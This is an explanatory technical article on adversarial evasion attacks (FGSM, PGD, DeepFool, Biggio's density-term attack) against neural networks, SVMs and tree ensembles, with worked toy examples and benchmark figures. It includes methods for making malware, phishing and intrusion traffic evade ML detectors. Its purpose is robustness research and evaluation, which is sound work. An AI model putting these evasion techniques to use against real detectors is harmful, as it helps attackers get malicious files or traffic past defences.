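# Which Adversarial Attacks Apply to Which Classifiers: Neural Networks, Support Vector Machines, Decision Trees and Random Forests

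## Classifier families and attacker access

A classifier takes an input, such as an image or a list of measurements from a network connection, and returns one label from a fixed set. An evasion attack changes an input at prediction time so that a trained classifier gives the wrong label. If the attack succeeds, the changed input is called an adversarial example. The attacker does not alter the model, as they would in data poisoning by tampering with the training data.

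Adversarial attacks are older than deep learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards agency NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace early cases to 1988 and cite 2004 work on fooling linear spam filters. In 2013 two research groups independently found that an attacker can produce adversarial examples for linear models and neural networks by following a gradient, the direction in which a function rises fastest. Research since then has focused mostly on neural networks and images. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) point out that security teams widely run random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which researchers have studied much less. An attack designed for a neural network may have no gradient to follow in a forest because the two models compute their predictions differently.

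### The smallest change and the fixed budget

Write x for the original input, x′ for the changed one and c for the classifier's label. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, state evasion as a search for the nearest input with a different label:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x)

Here d is some measure of distance. The smallest value it can take is the minimum adversarial distance of x.

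The other formulation fixes the distance in advance and asks how much damage fits inside it. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that dates from 2013, consider a malware detector with a real-valued decision function g, positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. Their attacker solves:

minimise g(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε

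The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. Pushing g just below zero already changes the label, but Biggio and colleagues argue that a confident mistake, with g far below zero, is more useful to the attacker because a defender can stop a barely successful example by shifting the decision threshold slightly. With more than two classes, attackers usually maximise a loss instead, which is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label.

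*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) calls the two families MinNorm and FixedBudget. Given the minimum distance that a MinNorm attack finds for each test input, an evaluator can count how many fall within any budget ε and so plot the whole curve of robust accuracy (the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack) against ε. A FixedBudget attack gives one point on that curve, and the evaluator has to rerun it for each additional point.

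Both formulations let the attacker pick any x′ within the distance limit. Real inputs often have further limits, which are added as extra constraints. For example, pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, and in the PDF malware that Biggio and colleagues studied, an attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove it.

### Four ways to measure a change

The distance d is nearly always one of four norms. The table shows the value of each for the same change, which adds 0.3 to one feature, subtracts 0.4 from a second and leaves a third unchanged.

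| Norm | What it measures | Value for (0.3, −0.4, 0) | Typical cheapest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of features changed | 2 | A few features, by any amount |
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | A few features, by modest amounts |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | Small changes over more features |
| L∞ (L-infinity) | Largest absolute change | 0.4 | A similar small change to every feature |

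A robustness figure is hard to interpret without its norm and the units of the features. If every feature is binary, such as whether a word occurs in an email, then L1 equals L0, and L∞ is 1 for any change, so L∞ can't distinguish a small change from a large one. Rajhans and Khawarev rescaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1, so their largest budget of 0.3 allows each feature to shift by 0.3 standard deviations. For pixels that run from 0 to 1, the same budget would allow a shift of 30% of the full range.

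### How each family computes its prediction

**Neural networks.** A feed-forward network applies its layers in sequence, f(x) = f_L(…f₂(f₁(x))). *ML Attack Models* (Lin, Dang et al., 2021) describes each layer as multiplying its input by a weight matrix, adding a bias vector and applying an activation function such as ReLU, which is max(0, z). The last layer outputs one raw score per class, the logits z₁ to z_K. The softmax function converts them into probabilities, exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

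The chain rule gives the gradient of any of these outputs with respect to the input. ReLU has no derivative at exactly zero, but computations rarely land there, so in practice a network has a gradient almost everywhere. This gradient is usually useful, but it can become very small. For a network with a single sigmoid output g, Biggio and colleagues derive a gradient in which every component contains the factor g(1 − g). This factor shrinks as the model becomes more confident, from 0.25 at g = 0.5 to about 0.0001 at g = 0.9999. Logits avoid this factor because they are computed before the sigmoid. The documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library of attacks and defences, recommends logits over probabilities for this kind of reason.

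**Linear support vector machines.** A linear SVM computes g(x) = w·x + b and classifies x by the sign of the result. Training chooses the weights w and the bias b so that the flat boundary g(x) = 0 lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. The gradient of g is w at every input, which makes linear SVMs especially easy targets for gradient-based attacks.

Later sections show attacks on a small example, the *toy SVM*, which has w = (3, −4) and b = 3. Its input is (2, 1), which scores 3·2 − 4·1 + 3 = 5, so the SVM predicts +1.

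**Kernel support vector machines.** Where no flat boundary separates the classes, an SVM can compare the input with stored training points:

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

Here yᵢ is the label of training point xᵢ, αᵢ is a weight from training, and the kernel k measures similarity. Most weights are zero, and the points with non-zero weights are the support vectors. The common RBF kernel is k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), with gradient −2γ k(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ). So g has a gradient everywhere, but its size depends heavily on γ, which sets how quickly similarity decays with distance. At a distance of 0.1 from a support vector, the slope of one kernel term is about 7.4 if γ is 100, but about 7 × 10⁻⁴¹, effectively zero, if γ is 10,000.

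In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) trained SVMs with these two values of γ on a toy data set with two features. Both models classified every test point correctly. Gradient descent moved two chosen points across the first model's decision boundary. Against the second model, the same points either moved away from the boundary or took many more steps to reach it, because the decision function was nearly flat over large parts of the input space.

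**Single decision trees.** A tree asks a sequence of questions about single features. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, describe the procedure: start at the root, test a condition of the form "feature f is below τ", go left if it holds and right if it does not, and repeat until reaching a leaf, which stores the output value. Each leaf therefore owns a box-shaped region of the input space. If leaf ℓ has region R_ℓ and value v_ℓ, the tree computes

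T(x) = Σ_ℓ v_ℓ · 1[x ∈ R_ℓ]

where the bracket is 1 for the leaf whose region contains x and 0 for the others. This is a piecewise-constant model. Inside a region the gradient is exactly zero, and at an edge, where the output jumps, there is no gradient.

**Random forests and gradient-boosted trees.** A random forest combines its trees by voting or by averaging their class probabilities. Gradient boosting adds up the trees' leaf values and, for a probability, passes the sum through a sigmoid. Kantchelian and colleagues cover both with one formula, f(x) = Σ T(x) over all the trees, and predict +1 when f(x) exceeds zero. An averaging forest fits this form once one half is subtracted from each leaf's probability. Adding trees creates more regions and smaller jumps between them, but the slope within each region is still zero because every tree's output is constant there.

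The second running example, the *toy forest*, has three trees with one split each:

- Tree 1 votes +1 if x₁ exceeds 0.5, and −1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 votes +1 if x₁ exceeds 0.6, and −1 otherwise.
- Tree 3 votes +1 if x₂ exceeds 0.3, and −1 otherwise.

The score is the sum of the votes, and its sign is the label. The input (0.45, 0.25) fails all three tests, so its score is −3 and its label is −1. Shifting either coordinate by less than 0.05 leaves the score unchanged.

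### What the attacker can read

Attack algorithms differ in what they need from the target model. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox specifies these needs in code because it has to determine which attacks can run on which models. Its *art.estimators* module has separate interfaces for models that can return a *loss gradient*, *class-score gradients* (one derivative vector for each class), or their *stored trees*. Users without this access might still see a model's *scores*, or only its *labels*. The toolbox's wrapper for black-box classifiers requires only a prediction function or a table of inputs and predicted labels.

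The loss gradient can be zero where the class-score gradient is not, as the toy SVM shows. SVMs usually train on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·g(x)), where y is the correct label. At the input (2, 1) with correct label +1, this is max(0, 1 − 5) = 0, and it stays zero nearby, so the loss gradient is zero. The gradient of the decision function at the same point is (3, −4). An attacker who uses the training loss therefore gets no direction in which to move this input, even though the model is the simplest one here. The attacker can get the exact direction by using the decision function instead, or a loss whose gradient never vanishes.

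| Family | Loss gradient | Class-score gradients | Scores | Labels | Stored trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Yes; can fade | Yes | Smooth or nearly so | Yes | None |
| Linear SVM | Yes; zero for hinge loss beyond the margin | Yes, constant | Linear | Yes | None |
| Kernel SVM | Same caution | Yes, if the kernel has a gradient; can be near zero | Smooth for common kernels | Yes | None |
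| Single tree | Zero inside each region | Zero inside each region | A few fixed values | Yes | Yes |
| Forest or boosted trees | Zero inside each region | Zero inside each region | Many small jumps | Yes | Yes |

Security researchers more often sort attacks by the attacker's knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system and a black-box attacker as one who can at most send queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between and may, for instance, know the architecture but not the parameters. These categories don't correspond to those in the table. Someone with a complete copy of a forest has white-box access and can read every split and leaf value, but has no useful gradient. Accordingly, the wrapper for a single tree in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.estimators.classification.scikitlearn* module has methods that return each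 node's feature, threshold and children, but no gradient method.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sort attacks by the information the attacker needs, into gradient-based, score-based, decision-based (label-only) and transfer-based attacks. They argue that label-only access is the realistic case for deployed systems, which rarely reveal scores. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, uses its gradients instead of the target's to create adversarial examples, and hopes that these examples also fool the target.

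### Defined, informed, near the minimum

Every attack on a model raises three separate questions, and a single robustness figure can obscure the answers to all of them.

An attack is defined for a model if the model can supply the inputs the algorithm needs. A search through stored splits is therefore undefined for a neural network. An attack that needs a loss gradient is undefined for a tree in any practical sense, and a well-built library will not run it.

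An attack can run to the end without getting any information about where the boundary lies. This happens with Han and Rubinstein's narrow-kernel SVM. Rajhans and Khawarev report a starker case with XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting library, which they trained to detect phishing addresses. They attacked it with ZOO, which estimates each slope by nudging a feature and comparing the loss before and after. ZOO needs only scores, so it can run on XGBoost, but nudges inside a leaf region don't change the loss. Accuracy, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3, was 0.980 under ZOO and 0.981 with no attack. Square Attack, which also needs only scores but tries random changes instead of estimating slopes, lowered the average to 0.362. It did so with 150 queries per input at each budget, while ZOO had 980, so query counts don't explain the gap. These are single runs on 300 test inputs, but the difference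 is far too large for that to matter much. ZOO's failure doesn't prove that the model is robust, because ZOO had hardly any chance of succeeding.

The distance to any adversarial example is an upper bound on the minimum distance, but the bound may be loose. To measure how loose it is for gradient-based attacks, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations on the same models and recorded the smallest distance that any of them found for each input. An attack scores 1 if it always matches this best known distance and 0 if it never succeeds within the range tested. The best known distance is also only an estimate of the minimum, though a better one than most evaluations have. Cinà and colleagues also found that different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results, so a large distance is sometimes due more to the code than to the model.

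For tree ensembles, an exact solver can replace the estimate, although the problem is NP-hard and the solver may be slow. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) used one to check network intrusion detectors. Under SimBA, a black-box attack that tries only the two ends of each feature's allowed interval, a random forest still detected 99.8% of the perturbed attack traffic at ε = 0.5, and XGBoost detected 99.3%. High rates like these can be misleading, as the 0.980 from ZOO was, and SimBA could have skipped over a tree's split points. The exact search confirmed that the ensembles were that robust within the permitted changes.

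## Gradient-step attacks: FGSM, basic iterative method and PGD

An attacker who can compute the gradient of the loss can use it once, to take a single step that raises the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this attack as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The basic iterative method and projected gradient descent (PGD) repeat the same kind of step many times, and PGD remains a standard attack on neural networks.

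### One step: FGSM

Write L(x, y) for the loss at input x with correct label y. The attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss most while no feature moves by more than ε. Close to x, the loss behaves roughly like a straight-line function of δ:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ, where g = ∇ₓL(x, y)

Each feature adds its own term to the sum, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. The best choice is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative, which gives the FGSM formula:

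x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Lin and colleagues also give a targeted version, in which the attacker subtracts ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)) from x to lower the loss for a chosen wrong label t.

Small changes to the input can have a large effect because they add up over the features. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a linear score with n weights of average magnitude m. FGSM shifts this score by εmn. With 784 pixels, an average magnitude of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the score moves by 7.84, although no pixel changes by more than a tenth of its range.

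For a linear score w·x + b, the gradient is w everywhere, so a linear approximation of the score is exact. If the loss always rises as the score moves against the correct label, as it does in logistic regression, FGSM finds the input with the highest loss within the L∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%.

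In a neural network the gradient changes from place to place, so the direction computed at x may be wrong a short distance away. A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show this. Call it the *toy network*:

g(x) = ReLU(x − 0.1) + ReLU(0.1 − x) − 0.05

This equals |x − 0.1| − 0.05, so the label is −1 for x between 0.05 and 0.15 and +1 outside that interval. At x = 0 the score is 0.05 and the label is +1. The score falls as x rises from 0, so FGSM with ε = 0.3 moves the input to 0.3, past the adversarial examples between 0.05 and 0.15. At x = 0.3 the score is 0.15, and the network is more confident in the correct label than before.

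FGSM still works well against networks that haven't been trained to resist it. Goodfellow and colleagues used it at ε = 0.25 to make a handwritten-digit network misclassify 89.4% of the images. But a larger ε does not reliably make the attack more effective. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacked the image classifier Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with pixel values from 0 to 255. FGSM halved the accuracy at ε = 2, and accuracy then stayed at about that level until ε = 32. A multi-step attack lowered accuracy further over this range, so the plateau came from FGSM's single step and not from the classifier.

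### Many small steps: the basic iterative method and PGD

Kurakin and colleagues repaired this by recomputing the gradient after each of many small steps. Their basic iterative method starts at x⁰ = x and repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Clip(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

where α is the step size. Clip returns any feature that has moved too far to the nearest value between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε, and also keeps it within the valid range for a pixel. On the toy network, steps of 0.04 take the input from 0 to 0.04 and then to 0.08, where the score is −0.03 and the label has changed.

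Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 per step and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. For ε = 16 that means 20 steps, four more than a pixel needs to change by ε. The method beat FGSM for ε below 48 but stopped improving at larger values.

PGD is nearly the same algorithm. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual test for neural networks, and in their version a run starts from a random point:

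1. Pick a random point in the box of allowed changes around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every feature by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the box, which for an L∞ budget means clipping each feature.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. If the label has not changed, start again from another random point.

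"Projection" means moving to the nearest allowed point. Under an L2 budget, the allowed region is a ball instead of a box, so projection scales the whole change down to length ε if it is longer. The sign in step 3 suits only L∞, so L2 versions usually divide the gradient by its length instead.

The toy network shows why the random start matters. With a step of 0.2, an attack that begins at x = 0 moves to 0.2, where the slope has the opposite sign, and then back to 0. It keeps alternating between these two points and fails because the label at both is +1. From a random start at −0.12, the same step size takes the attack to 0.08 in one step, and it succeeds.

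Mądry and colleagues checked whether PGD often gets stuck at poor solutions on real networks. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were very similar. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only loss gradients would find much better solutions, and they called PGD a "universal" attack of this kind.

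Their accuracy figures show that extra computation still strengthens an attack, at least against networks with a defence. They defended their networks with adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples made by PGD. At ε = 0.3, their digit classifier kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM and 93.2% under a single PGD run of 40 steps. With 20 restarts the figure fell to 90.4%, and with 100 steps in each of the 20 runs it fell to 89.3%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the defended network had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. Restarts can lower robust accuracy even if typical losses are nearly the same from every start, because the attack succeeds if any start changes the label.

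For an undefended network, such refinements hardly matter. FGSM alone took the undefended digit classifier from 99.2% to 6.4%.

### How far the steps can reach

K steps of size α can move a feature by at most K·α. If K·α is smaller than ε, PGD cannot reach some of the perturbations the budget allows, and it can look weaker than FGSM, which moves each feature by the full ε in one step.

Rajhans and Khawarev encountered this with a small network (hidden layers of 64 and 32 units) trained on UNSW-NB15, a data set of network traffic for intrusion detection. Their robustness index is accuracy averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.30, so a lower value means a stronger attack. They had earlier found PGD weaker than FGSM, which is odd because PGD refines FGSM, so they reran PGD at five step sizes, with ten steps each.

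| Attack | Step size | Furthest a feature can move | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε | ε | 0.713 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.05 | 0.50, clipped to ε | 0.679 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.10 | 1.00, clipped to ε | 0.674 |

PGD beats FGSM only in the two rows where it can move a feature by the full amount that every budget allows. With the smallest step, it leaves the network's accuracy close to the 0.774 measured without any attack in the main results. The default step was 0.01, which let PGD move a feature by at most 0.10. Six of the ten budgets tested were larger than that, and at those budgets PGD could move a feature no further than at ε = 0.10.

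Rajhans and Khawarev instead say that PGD struggles at small budgets because clipping keeps it away from the edge. But clipping doesn't prevent an input from reaching the edge. At ε = 0.033, four steps of 0.01 in one direction would move a feature by 0.04, and clipping would then place it exactly on the edge. They also say that ten steps of 0.01 add up to the full budget of 0.30, but the total is 0.10. They describe the effect as specific to rescaled tabular data, though the same arithmetic applies to pixels.

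They recommend setting α to ε divided by the number of steps. This would have avoided the worst of the problem, since α would be 0.03 at the largest budget. But ten steps would then move a feature by at most ε, so it would reach the edge from its original value only if every step went the same way. A random start can place it up to 2ε from that edge.

### How researchers now configure PGD

Recent work mostly scales the step size with the budget ε and takes enough steps to cover well over ε in total. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses ten steps of 0.25ε and calls this choice conventional. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used 20 steps of 0.25ε on small clothing images, with a random start and three restarts, and counted an input as robust only if it survived all three. The loss levelled off before the twentieth step.

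Too large a step also makes the attack less successful. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, compared step sizes in an attack that used several detectors' gradients to fool a different one. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), ten steps of 0.01 succeeded on 64.8% of attempts, steps of 0.03 on 57.6% and steps of 0.05 on 40.1%. When ε was doubled, 0.03 became the best of the three, at 78.7%. A step size carried over from another experiment may therefore be too large or too small.

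| Set-up | Steps | Step size | Total reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ε = 16 | 20 | 1 | 1.25ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, digits, ε = 0.3 | 40 | 0.01 | 1.3ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, photographs, ε = 8 | 20 | 2 | 5ε |
| *RAID*, best 10-step setting at 8/255 | 10 | 0.01 | 3.2ε |
| *The Shape of Events* | 10 | 0.25ε | 2.5ε |
| Durgule | 20 | 0.25ε | 5ε |
| Rajhans and Khawarev, default at ε = 0.3 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.33ε |

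Researchers disagree more about the number of steps. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) cites a long-standing recommendation of at least 1,000 steps. Most successful attacks need far fewer. Against an undefended image classifier, an attack with steps of ε/4 changed the predicted label of half the images within three steps. Against defended networks, some images take thousands of steps to misclassify, so an evaluator who stops at 20 counts them as robust.

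Most of the computation in long runs goes to images on which PGD will never succeed, and Doldo and colleagues found a way to stop early on many of them. In basic PGD, each point depends only on the previous one, so a run that returns to a point it has already visited will repeat the same loop until it ends, as happened on the toy network with steps of 0.2. Doldo and colleagues store a short fingerprint of each point and stop at the first repeat. This gives exactly the same robust accuracy as the full run, with up to 96% less computation. On real image classifiers, they saw these loops only on the edge of the box, where the gradient step repeatedly moves the point outwards and the projection moves it back.

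The loops come from the constant step size. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrite a sign step as an ordinary gradient step with size α/|gᵢ| for each feature. Ordinary gradient methods converge when their steps shrink near the best point, but here the effective step grows as the gradient approaches zero, so the attack bounces around the solution. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) derives the same relation and notes that these steps can fail to converge even on convex problems, which are the easiest kind.

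Tao and colleagues also made adversarial examples on one network and tested them on another. The success rate fell from 37.1% with two iterations to 15.5% with 20. They attribute the drop to the step-size rule, but longer runs may also fit the first network too closely. Because the test measured transfer, it doesn't show that PGD gets weaker with more steps against the model whose gradients it uses.

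One remedy is to shrink the steps during the run. Auto-PGD, part of the AutoAttack test suite, starts with a step of 2ε and adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous movement. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) says that the algorithm checks progress at set iterations and, when it halves the step, returns to the best point found so far. It is unclear how much this improves on a long run of basic PGD. Doldo and colleagues found that Auto-PGD often did about as well as fixed-step PGD or worse. They also note that on ImageNet, fixed-step PGD typically comes within one percentage point of the robust accuracy found by an ensemble of attacks that needs much more compute.

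### Linear SVMs: the loss can hide the gradient

FGSM should work best on a linear SVM, because the SVM's score is an exactly linear function of the input. But whether the attack works at all depends on which function the attacker differentiates.

The toy SVM, with w = (3, −4) and b = 3, has a zero hinge-loss gradient at its input (2, 1). The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns (2, 1) unchanged for every ε. The basic iterative method starts at the same point, so it also returns (2, 1).

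PGD's random start rarely makes the attack succeed. At ε = 0.75 the box contains adversarial examples, but the hinge loss is above zero only in one small corner. A uniformly random start lands in that corner about 3% of the time, and from anywhere else PGD stays where it started.

If the attacker descends the score instead, one step is enough:

x′ = x − ε · sign(w) = (2 − ε, 1 + ε)

The new score is 3(2 − ε) − 4(1 + ε) + 3 = 5 − 7ε, which is negative when ε exceeds 5/7, or about 0.714. At ε = 0.72, the input becomes (1.28, 1.72) and scores −0.04. Because the score is linear, FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the L∞ budget, so no attack with a budget below 5/7 can change the label.

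The attacker could also keep the FGSM formula but replace the hinge loss with the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·g(x))). At a score of 5 its gradient is only about (−0.020, 0.027), but FGSM uses only the signs, so it still takes a full-size step in the right direction. The same holds for a confident neural network, as long as the computer doesn't round the very small gradient to zero.

Robustness figures for SVMs are easy to get wrong, because when FGSM is run on the training loss, confidently classified inputs keep their predicted labels at every perturbation budget.

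Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, avoided the loss altogether. Their SVM has several classes and trains one linear score per class, wₖ·x + bₖ, with the highest score deciding the label. For an input that the model correctly assigns to class k, they compute

x′ = x − ε · wₖ / ‖wₖ‖

This is the L2 counterpart of FGSM on the score, because the score falls fastest within an L2 ball in the direction −w. On the toy SVM, ‖w‖ = 5 and a step of length ε lowers the score to 5 − 5ε, so the label changes just above ε = 1. Papernot and colleagues describe the direction as orthogonal to the weight vector, but their formula moves the input along it. An orthogonal step would leave the score unchanged. For example, a step along (4, 3) on the toy SVM changes the score by 3·4 − 4·3 = 0.

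With more than two classes, the formula is only a heuristic. It lowers the score of class k as fast as possible, but another class's score still has to overtake it, and a smaller change in another direction may achieve that. On handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues chose ε = 1.5 for SVMs and ε = 0.3 for FGSM on networks so that each attack fooled its own model on nearly every image. These values are not comparable because 1.5 is an L2 length, whereas a change of 0.3 to all 784 pixels would have an L2 length of 8.4.

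The same paper lists SVMs as non-differentiable, alongside decision trees. This is true of the function Papernot and colleagues wrote down, sgn(w·x + b), which returns only a label, so it is flat on both sides of the decision boundary and jumps at the boundary. A neural network's predicted label is non-differentiable for the same reason. But the SVM's score, w·x + b, has gradient w at every point, and their own attack uses that gradient. A decision tree computes its label without a smooth score, so SVMs and decision trees belong in different categories for an attacker.

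### Kernel SVMs: the gradient fades with distance

In the RBF kernel, the squared distance ‖x − xᵢ‖² has gradient 2(x − xᵢ), so the chain rule gives the gradient of the whole score as

∇g(x) = −2γ Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ)

An attacker who descends g therefore moves away from the positive support vectors and towards the negative ones, and nearby support vectors affect each step much more than distant ones.

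Let r be the distance from x to one support vector. Without the weight αᵢ, its term in the gradient has size 2γr·exp(−γr²). For γ = 1, this peaks at about 0.86 when r is roughly 0.7, then falls to 0.0007 at r = 3 and about 10⁻¹⁰ at r = 5. When every support vector is far away, the gradient vanishes and the score approaches b, so the whole outer region gets the label that matches the sign of b.

Sign steps keep their full length in such a region, but their direction becomes less informative. Far from the support vectors, the nearest one dominates the sum, so the gradient depends on little else. In 32-bit arithmetic with γ = 1, the exponential rounds to exactly zero beyond a distance of about 10, and the gradient then no longer has a sign.

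### The density term of Biggio and colleagues

The attack that Biggio and colleagues introduced in 2013 has a partial answer to flat regions. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, set it out in full for SVMs. To the score that the attacker minimises, they add a second term:

minimise g(x′) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x′ − xᵢ)/h) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε

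The sum runs over n known legitimate samples and estimates how densely they lie around x′. The function k is largest when x′ is close to a sample, h sets how quickly k falls with distance, and λ sets the term's weight. The attacker therefore gains by moving x′ closer to legitimate samples as well as by lowering the score. Where g is flat, this second term can still provide a direction for the next step.

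The algorithm is similar to PGD but came four years earlier. It computes the gradient of the whole objective, scales it to length 1, takes a fixed step against it and projects back into the allowed region. It stops when the objective hardly changes, so without the density term it would also stop on a plateau of g. For features that must be whole numbers, it changes only the feature with the largest gradient, provided the change is allowed and lowers the objective.

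Biggio and colleagues first tried the attack on a linear SVM that separates 3s from 7s. With λ = 0, the SVM soon labelled a 3 as a 7, but the image did not look much like a 7. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

Their second test was on PDF malware. The features count how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in a file. The researchers set each detector to flag 0.5% of legitimate files by mistake and measured how many malicious files escaped detection. Without the density term, adding 5 to 10 keywords was nearly always enough to evade the linear SVM. A linear SVM's gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the same keyword, in most cases */Linearized*. Under an L1 limit, repeatedly adding the keyword that lowers a linear score most per addition is the best strategy. SVMs with an RBF kernel were harder to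 evade.

With λ = 500, the density term made evasion of the linear SVM less successful, because the attacker already had the best direction and the extra term pulled the attack away from it. Against an RBF SVM with γ = 1, the term made evasion significantly more successful when the attacker knew the model exactly. Plain descent had been ending in local minima that the detector still flagged, which made the RBF SVM look more secure than it was. The density term steered the attack towards regions with more legitimate files, where the score was lower. An attacker with only a substitute model gained no significant advantage from the term.

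### Trees have no slope to follow

The score of a tree or forest is constant inside each region and has no gradient at the edges, so the gradient gives no direction for a step. Changing the loss doesn't help, because the chain rule multiplies the loss's gradient by the model's gradient, which is zero inside each region.

In the toy forest, the input (0.45, 0.25) has label −1. Moving it to (0.51, 0.31) flips the votes of trees 1 and 3, which raises the score from −3 to +1 and changes the label. An L∞ budget just above 0.05 is therefore enough. But if a program supplied zeros as the gradient, FGSM and the basic iterative method would return the original input at every budget, and the forest would wrongly appear perfectly robust.

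This resembles the toy SVM case, but there the attacker could recover the exact direction by using the score instead of the loss. That doesn't work on a forest, because its score is as flat as its loss. Rajhans and Khawarev therefore ran FGSM and PGD only on their neural network and used black-box attacks on the forests.

Biggio and colleagues suggested relying on the density term when a model's score is not smooth enough for gradient descent, and they expected their method to extend to decision trees. On a tree, the density term would move the sample toward the nearest dense group of legitimate samples, without using any information from the tree. The sample could cross several of the tree's regions before its label changed, and the label might not change at all.

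PGD with a random start may succeed against a forest, but only by chance, because the forest's gradients are zero and the input stays where it starts. On the toy forest at ε = 0.1, a start is adversarial if both features land in the top quarter of their ranges. This region covers a sixteenth of the box, so a single random start has a 6% chance of success, and twenty restarts would succeed about 72% of the time. If ten features had to land in the top quarter, the chance per start would be about one in a million.

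## DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest change that alters the label. FGSM and PGD instead start from a fixed budget ε and usually use most of it. On the toy SVM, FGSM at ε = 2 moves both features by 2, although a change of just over 0.714 is enough to flip the label.

### The distance to a flat boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, begin with a two-class model whose score is g(x) = w·x + b, as in a linear SVM. A change r moves the score to g(x) + w·r, so it reaches the boundary when w·r = −g(x). Any part of r at right angles to w adds length without changing the score. The shortest r therefore lies along w:

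r = −(g(x) / ‖w‖₂²) · w, with length |g(x)| / ‖w‖₂

On the toy SVM, g(x) = 5 and ‖w‖₂ = 5, so r = −(5/25)·(3, −4) = (−0.6, 0.8). This moves the input an L2 distance of 1, from (2, 1) to (1.4, 1.8), where the score is zero. DeepFool then multiplies r by 1.02, an overshoot that moves the input across the boundary to (1.388, 1.816), where the score is −0.1 and the label is −1.

For other norms, Hölder's inequality gives the distance. It states that |w·r| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖r‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. Since |w·r| has to equal |g(x)|, no change can have a p-norm below |g(x)| / ‖w‖_q. The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. The dual of L∞ is L1, and the change that attains the bound moves every feature by the same amount:

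r = −(g(x) / ‖w‖₁) · sign(w)

This is an FGSM step on the score, with ε set to the exact value that reaches the boundary.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of w = (3, −4) | Distance from (2, 1) | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | L2: 5 | 5/5 = 1 | (1.4, 1.8) |
| L∞ | L1: 7 | 5/7 ≈ 0.714 | (1.286, 1.714) |
| L1 | L∞: 4 | 5/4 = 1.25 | (2, 2.25) |

For a linear SVM these distances are exact, because the formula gives the nearest point on the boundary and every point beyond the boundary has the other label. An evaluator can therefore calculate robust accuracy without running an attack, by counting the correctly classified inputs whose distance exceeds ε. The same formula gives the margin of the hard-margin SVM that Lin and colleagues describe, in which every training point must satisfy y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 and so lies at least 1/‖w‖₂ from the boundary.

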